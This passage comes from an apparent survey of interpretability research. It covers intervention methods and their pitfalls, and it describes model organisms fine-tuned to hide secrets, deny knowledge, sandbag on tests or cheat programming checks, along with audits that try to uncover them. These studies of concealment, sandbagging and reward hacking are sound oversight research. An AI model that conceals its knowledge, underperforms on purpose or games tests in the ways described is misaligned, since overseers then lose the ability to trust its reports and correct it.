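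The board encoding only partly explains the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the board first became fully decodable with the layer where the readout would first give the right moves. Late in the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. The researchers suggest that the network also has simpler rules for positions with few empty squares. Editing the encoded board in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors. A successful edit can therefore show that a network uses an encoding without showing that the network needs it.

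In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello task with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They reported up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test of whether the models had learned the board layout.

### What steering adds

The edits by Nanda and colleagues are an example of steering, adding a fixed direction to hidden states to push the output towards a concept. Steering needs no second input, and a researcher can apply the same direction to any prompt and vary its strength. If the output changes steadily as the strength increases, that is further evidence that the direction affects the output.

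Swapping replaces an internal state's value with one the network computed on a real input. Steering shifts the existing value by a chosen amount, which may push it far outside its usual range. Some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

A steering effect can also be trivial. If a researcher adds the difference between the YES and NO rows of the readout to the last hidden state, the margin of YES over NO rises by the squared length of that difference. This makes YES more likely in every network and for every question, whether or not the network represents anything relevant. So if adding a direction makes the model say "valid" more often, that doesn't by itself show that the direction encodes an argument's validity. The same edit should also make the model answer NO when the question is reversed so that NO means "valid", and should change other answers that depend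 on validity.

Steering can also test whether a network carries an edited value through its later computation. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a network with a 192-number hidden state to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They wanted to edit the state once, as if one object had a different velocity, and then let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input.

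Liu and Chen collected the differences between hidden states with and without changes in the objects' velocity, and found that edits restricted to four dimensions were enough to make the network continue along the intended path. A separate linear formula chose each edit from the objects' current state and the requested change in velocity. The method met a preregistered requirement to work on at least two of three newly trained networks, but edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity. The researchers do not conclude that the network stores the motion in four dimensions, because the effect of an edit quickly spread to the rest of the hidden state.

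### How a swap can mislead

DAS selects a direction along which swapping has the desired effect, but Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping can have that effect even along a direction the network does not use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (x, y). The entry x is 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but no later layer reads it. The output equals y, which is 0 for every real input. The network therefore represents whether the subject is plural but never uses that information.

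Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and swap along it from a plural state, (1, 0), into a singular one, (−1, 0). Their components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

h' = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. Swapping the other way, from the singular state into the plural one, gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The result matches the plurality of the source every time, so the interchange accuracy is perfect. The direction combines x, which differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, with y, which affects the output but never differs between inputs. The swap converts variation in x into a change in y.

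Researchers can detect the problem in this example by also swapping the whole state, x alone, and y alone. The first two swaps turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leave the output at 0, and the third changes nothing. An effect that appears only when the researcher swaps a particular mixture of the state's components is suspicious.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small. That MLP has 3,072 activations, which an output matrix reduces to 768 numbers that are then added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. The team used DAS to find a direction for name position in the activations and, for comparison, another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then repeated each swap using only part of the direction. For the MLP, they kept the part that affects the output matrix's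 result, and for the residual stream, the part that affects the main name-copying heads.

| What the patch replaced | Share of margin removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
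| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP removed nearly half the margin, but replacing all the MLP's activations slightly increased it. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates. The researchers could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one shows little about what the MLP has learned.

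They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything the network has computed at a position passes through it. Information can bypass an MLP's edited activations through the residual stream, so an MLP that plays no part in a task may still contain a misleading direction.

They found the same pattern for facts. Swapping activations along a learned direction inside an MLP could make a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but replacing all the MLP's activations had almost no effect. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that did not seem to store it.

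### The dispute over "illusions"

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied that these results are discoveries about how networks encode information, not illusions. Hidden states naturally vary along directions that do not affect the next layer, so a genuine encoding will usually have a component with no effect on that layer. They argue that a test that rejects directions for having such a component will also reject good explanations.

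Wu and colleagues' main example is a network with three hidden values, taken from the paper by Makelov and colleagues. Given an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the third entry carries the signal. Replacing its value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. The third entry's direction is (0, 0, 1), but the readable part of that direction is only (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this part gives an output of 1.8. By the standard that Makelov and colleagues applied to the MLP, the third entry would count as an illusion.

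However, this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, while the definition of a swap requires length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the discrepancy, rather than enlarging it as Wu and colleagues state. The swapped state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third entry passes.

The same is true of (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues give as the illusory direction in this network. Because the network outputs only one number, the readable part of any direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Comparing a direction with its readable part can therefore fail to detect a misleading swap, even though the comparison separated the two cases in GPT-2.

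Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove half of a tiny margin, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any behaviour. But the typical starting margin is 3.5, so removing half is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and that three parts with an effect this large would change it.

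The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which tests only whether the network can be made to return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues consider this test uninformative because almost any network would pass it. They say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others.

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Both found name position in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither found good evidence that the MLP supplies it. They disagree about whether high interchange accuracy on new examples is enough. The (x, y) network shows that it isn't, because a swap along the diagonal succeeds every time while the network ignores x. Swapping the whole component is a useful further check, but it can also mislead if the component contains two real signals that normally cancel.

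### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

DAS uses rotations, which assume that the network encodes each intermediate result along a set of directions. Since some concepts have non-linear encodings, it seems natural to allow more flexible maps from hidden states to the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, the test becomes almost meaningless. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions:

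- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and entries to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists. Roughly, each state identifies its input and every answer has some state that produces it, so a flexible enough map can make each swap result in a state with the required output. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen state into an answer.

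Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. On the four-item comparison task, a flexible map reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models, which have publicly released checkpoints from throughout training, on the task of choosing between two names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With the most flexible map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every step, including before training, but with a linear map, interchange accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

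A researcher who used only the flexible map would conclude that the network had followed the algorithm from the start, thousands of steps before it could do the task. The linear results look more believable, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify this intuition. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers face the same problem when choosing how powerful a probe should be, and adding an intervention does not solve it.

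Testing a map on inputs unlike its training examples helps. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test set did not appear in the training set. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some of them will work on the rest. Good results on held-out examples that resemble the training examples are not enough, since the flexible maps also achieved those on untrained networks.

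### States that no input produces

A swap uses values from real inputs, but combining parts of two real states can still create an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second entry from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Some swap of this kind will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box lined up with the entries being swapped.

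Three common methods for editing internal states, including DAS and adding the difference between two averages, all produced states that were farther from natural states than natural states are from each other. This is harmless if the edited state differs from a natural one only in ways that later layers ignore, because the output is then the same as it would have been for the natural state.

In other cases, an unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four-number states and a unit that computes

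max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

This unit is 0 for all four natural states in the example. Two of these belong to class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two to class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Steering from B to A by the difference between the class averages adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network's answer changes to A as intended, but only because of a unit that never contributes to A on real inputs. The unit can also affect other outputs, so an edit that looks successful in one context may produce a different answer in another.

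Grant and colleagues propose a training objective that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding this objective with a small weight to the usual DAS objective moved the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, they trained with a version of the new objective alone. This reduced a measure of distance from natural states to 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was above 99% with both. The directions learned with the new objective also worked better on new classes. Staying close to natural states reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a silent part of the network.

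The Othello edits probably also created unnatural states, especially for boards that no game could reach. But accidentally activating an inactive unit seems unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of a thousand different altered boards. The more detailed the predicted change in output, the less likely an unnatural state is to produce it by chance.

### What a successful swap proves

A successful swap proves that the later part of the network can respond to the edited state in the predicted way. To conclude that the network uses the concept in ordinary runs, a researcher also has to rule out the possibility that the edit worked through an inactive direction, a flexible map or an unnatural state. The Othello experiments and the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 meet this standard much better than the direction in GPT-2's MLP. As with erasure, an edit that has no effect is weaker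 evidence than one that works.

The name-order patch makes GPT-2 choose the wrong name, so it shows how the network does a task it could already do. An edit shows a hidden capability only if it produces correct answers that the network would not otherwise give, and the information in those answers comes from the network, not from the edit.

When the margin in the two-number network from the start is h2 + 5, the network always answers YES. Subtracting 5 from h2 on every sentence makes all its answers correct. Because the edit is the same for every sentence, the information about plurality must come from the network. When the margin is h1, a researcher could also get perfect answers by setting h1 to 10 for plural subjects and −10 for singular ones. But the researcher would have to know each answer in advance, and the edit would work equally well on a network that had never received the sentence.

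Copying a state from another run falls between these cases. The experiment that moved hidden states from a written chain of reasoning into a run that answers directly used states the network itself had computed. A correct answer after the states are moved shows that the later layers can use the result of the reasoning, but not that the network could have reached that result without writing out the steps.

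## Models trained to conceal something the researchers know

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary language model contains, so researchers can't count how often a probe misses information that the model's answers leave out, or falsely detects it. Several groups get around this by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on chosen examples) so that it acquires a fact or habit that its answers hide. They then test whether someone who doesn't know the secret can find it. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

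Planted secrets also let researchers compare methods fairly. An auditor can often learn a lot just by questioning a model, so the useful comparison is between an internal method and the best method that uses only inputs and outputs.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the error is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

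The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice's name. Such a probe could learn to detect the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these are the same for Alice. They differ for Bob, so the researchers tested the probes on his prompts and calculated

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. On questions where the two characters disagree, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It mostly kept tracking the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one.

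Since labels are hardest to get for difficult questions, the researchers also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUC was 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels, recovered 54%. When trained on all the prompts, including Bob's hard ones, it recovered only 15%, although the ability to use such unlabelled data was supposed to be its advantage.

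Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on late layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. To avoid choosing a layer with hindsight, the researchers used the earliest layer whose probe worked nearly as well as the best one on the kind of prompt used for training.

The researchers also tried to detect untruthful answers without recovering the right ones. A detector learned what probe scores across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. It did worst on three tasks in which the characters' answers differed little, which suggests that it mostly detected the change in behaviour, though it may partly have responded to the name Bob.

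The study compares probes with the answers the model gives as Bob, so it doesn't show that probes work better than good questioning. An auditor who knew about the cue could get correct answers by changing the name to Alice. The design may also favour probes, because the same fine-tuning that teaches Bob's errors rewards the model for keeping the correct answers available for Alice.

### Secret words and facts

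In another design, the model uses information but denies having it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data. Both questioning the model and examining its internals recovered the word.

A larger study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal it. Another gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret, since an auditor could otherwise fail because there was nothing to find. For example, when they asked the Taboo model for hints about a word of its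 choice, it consistently chose the secret one.

A smaller language model played the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. Two of the internal tools were:

- The logit lens, which applies the readout to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring words.
- A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at what activates it.

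Both tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, before it had learned the secret, so the improvement came from the planted information.

The best results still came from an input-output method called prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a variant that has the model write the user's next message led to success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. No method worked well by itself on direct questions about the Taboo word.

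Cywiński and colleagues explain that internal tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret. Its hidden states therefore contain the secret in only some runs, and a tool that finds nothing during one refusal might find the secret in another run.

### Blind audits

These auditors knew what kind of secret to look for. In a harder test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had human teams investigate a model without knowing what its training had instilled. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the models that rate answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in that audit, so the number of successful teams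 doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

Every team in that audit had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms, in a game run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that did not. The three that did not could have unusual habits that made them look suspicious.

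A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones, using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

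The probes were more useful than the input-output methods. They pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. The most effective technique was training a model on a single correct answer from the test in question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to provide reliable error rates.

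### Questioning compared with internal tools

Human auditors can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which could investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to admit it, some more strongly than others.

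With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three input-output tools did much better:

- Having the model continue a plain text outside the chat format raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's messages raised success to 53.2%.
- Prefilling raised success to 51.6%.

Internal tools helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions, five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best input-output tool raised it to 86.6%. For models given the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points compared with having no extra tool.

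The input-output tools led partly because a second language model wrote many varied prompts for each of the three and returned all the results. Without this help, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than conversation. Most of the internal tools read hidden states from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they might also improve with prompts better suited to the investigation.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The sparse autoencoder helped more in another case, where the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with the tool, compared with one of 16 by conversation.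 With each of two input-output tools, the agent detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms on harmless models, since every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent could also submit ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, address a different weakness in such comparisons. If a model readily explains itself, a tool can appear to reveal its internal workings when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let I be the information that its output provides about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the auditor already has from earlier questions and explanations. Then

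0 ≤ gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

with I measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If a tool adds nothing, the gain is zero, and if it adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models explained their rule correctly, some had no training in explaining themselves, and some confidently described a false rule. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

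| Information given to the auditor | Accuracy with no training in explanation (%) | Correct explanations (%) | False explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
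| Decisions, with a vote among all rules that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributes to the logit margin between "yes" and "no". It does this using gradients, which measure how the margin responds to small changes. It was the best internal method, but asking the models worked better when they explained themselves correctly. When they didn't, an auditor with relevance patching scored about four to five points higher than the same auditor without it.

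This advantage looks smaller beside the last row of the table, where a simple program that also uses only inputs and outputs nearly matches relevance patching when the explanations are false. But the program was given the form of the rules in advance, and an auditor of a real model would not have that information. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts mattered. Without training in explanation, it scored 78.4 on a 100-point measure, compared with 68.0 for the program.

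Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other internal tools failed. For relevance patching, whether the rule used a fact explained more than half the variation in that fact's score. For the logit lens, a fact's role in the rule explained only about 2% of the variation, while which fact it was, such as colour or brand, explained nearly half. The logit lens therefore detected which facts could be decoded rather than which ones the model used.

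### Whether planted secrets are easier to find

The main objection to all these studies is that fine-tuning may store a secret more simply than ordinary training would. If so, a method that finds planted secrets could miss real ones.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through 33 fine-tuned models and the models they came from, and averaged the difference between their hidden states over the first few tokens. The average difference still showed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's hidden states produced recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

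An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only question the models reached 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Taken alone, this is the clearest success for an internal method in these studies, but Minder and colleagues treat it as a warning about the models. Because all the training examples shared a subject, a model could reduce its loss by keeping that subject constantly active. Removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted.

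Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed in unrelated conversations, and internal tools looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. They later added such conversations, and the scores described earlier come from the corrected models.

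Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection more systematically. They used seven training methods to teach small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that most models showed the behaviour about equally often, because a stronger habit might be easier to detect. Their tools included activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

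With an activation oracle, an auditor identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk during a stage of the model's ordinary training rather than afterwards, and 16.3% when the model had learned it from another model's answers. How a model acquires a behaviour can therefore affect how easily an auditor can identify it from the model's activations, even when the behaviour occurs equally often.

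This is good evidence for the objection, since the training that most resembled normal development produced some of the least readable models. But the quirks were simple, and the models had only about a billion parameters. Mixing in unrelated data was also a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and little different in the other four.

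Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted secrets are still informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to work on something more complicated. This is reasonable for their models, but planted behaviour isn't always easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that learned to sandbag by accident. Direct training can instil the behaviour without any written reasoning that would reveal it.

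Artificial training can also favour methods that question the model. The text-continuation tool in *AuditBench* has the model write something like its training documents, and it did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its 86.6% may therefore be as much a product of the training method as the internal traces that Minder and colleagues found are. Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the secret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that models can display a planted behaviour equally often but differ greatly in general conversational ability, and recommends checking both.

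### Concealment that researchers did not plant

A stronger reply to the objection is to test the same methods on concealment that researchers did not create for an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Researchers can check the facts elsewhere, so they know what a truthful answer would contain.

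One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 26% of the relevant facts across ten answers to each of 90 questions. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it produced 73%. The new training data did not contain the additional facts, so they must already have been in the model.

The researchers also compared ways to detect false answers. The simplest was to show the censored model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes took less compute to run and did about as well on the smaller of two Qwen models, but worse on the larger one. The team found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders helped. Internal methods again failed to beat questioning, so the result doesn't depend on secrets planted for an experiment.

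Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted or deliberately hidden. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour.

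Predictions did not improve with access to three interpretability tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in words. All three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. This difference would be expected if planted behaviour is unusually easy to read from a model's internals.

But the task had changed as well. Finding a secret requires a tool to reveal what a hidden state contains, while predicting the effect of a new prompt requires knowing what causes the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but for the changes that did affect behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A tool could therefore read natural hidden states accurately and still fail this test. Testing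 whether natural behaviour is harder to read than planted behaviour would require giving the same tools the same task on both.

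## Reading deployed models' internal states as words

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has already labeled. Someone auditing a deployed model often doesn't know what to look for, so a tool that turns any hidden state into words would be more useful. Researchers have had a simple tool of this kind since 2020. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two more powerful ones and used them to look for things that Claude represents but does not output. The text these tools produce is much easier to read than a list of numbers, but it can still be wrong.

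### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, one of the tools in the secret-word experiments, goes back to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist in 2020. It treats an earlier layer's hidden state h as if it were the last one, rescaling it and applying the readout matrix W:

scores = W · norm(h)

The logit lens often works because layers only add to the residual stream, so a state from a late middle layer already resembles the final one. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At lower layers, the lens returned ordinary continuations such as "been" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

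The logit lens is less reliable at earlier layers, where a network may store a concept along a different direction from the one the readout uses. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (h1, h2). An early layer records "spider" in h2, a later layer adds h2 to h1, and the readout uses h1 as the score for "spider". For the early state (0, 1), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, although the network's final score is 1.

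Belrose and colleagues (2023) proposed the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant. The matrix and constant are trained to make the lens's predictions match the model's final output. The lens is therefore good at predicting the next word, but much worse at finding concepts that the model computes without saying them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a question that Claude answers by first identifying Mars and then recalling its colour. From about 38% of the way through the network, the lens returned "red" and ranked "Mars" lower.

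### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model says later. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state at layer ℓ, position t)

where the average covers 1,000 ordinary texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens applies this matrix before the readout:

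scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

In the spider example, the later layer turns (h1, h2) into (h1 + h2, h2). The derivative of the new first entry is 1 with respect to both h1 and h2, so the score for "spider" becomes h1 + h2. For the state (0, 1), that gives the correct value of 1.

Each row of W · J_ℓ is a direction that corresponds to one word in the vocabulary. On average across texts, moving a hidden state along that direction makes the word more likely, immediately or later. A derivative computed on a single text would also reflect how the model was using the concept in that text.

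Anthropic commissioned a public review from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda explains why derivatives work better here than the tuned lens's regression. A regression also captures what later layers usually compute from a concept, while a derivative measures the effect of a very small change to the state, which doesn't trigger that computation.

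A small example shows the difference. Let x be 1 if the state contains "spider" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the later layers keep x and also add this amount to the score for "eight":

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

The function is almost 0 when x is 0 and almost 1 when x is 1. A regression on these two cases has a slope of about 1, so it returns "eight" as strongly as "spider". The J-lens uses the derivative, which is only about 0.001 at either value, so it returns only "spider".

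Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each required a known, unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, rhyme and translation. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which they regard as an advantage because they did not design it to do this. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens to its including later positions, since a model often retrieves a fact well before using it.

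On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens did. But the J-lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a network.

### Concepts that appear during an unrelated task

Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that never reach the output by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens returned "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens returned "nine" at one group of layers and "seven" at later ones. The target concepts almost never appeared without such an instruction.

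In another version, the researchers told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the same sentence. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" still appeared in the J-lens output. Across 40 concepts, the named concept reached the lens's top five words in nearly every trial, whether the model was told to think about it or to avoid thinking about it.

The bridge is a weaker example than the fruit or the arithmetic because the word was in the prompt, whereas the model had to come up with "orange" and "seven" itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. The bridge result therefore shows that a word from the prompt can persist in hidden states during an unrelated task.

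When the model was told not to think about something, the J-lens also returned "damn" in 82% of trials and a word beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the rates were 30% and 17%. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude seems to notice its own lapse. The paper is more cautious, because these words may be a response to the instruction rather than to a failure to follow it.

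### Swapping unspoken concepts

A concept that appears in a lens's output may not affect the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the hidden states. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of the state lay along each word's direction and exchanged the two amounts. If the two directions were the first two coordinates, the swap would turn the state (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2).

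Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping its internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers at different layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

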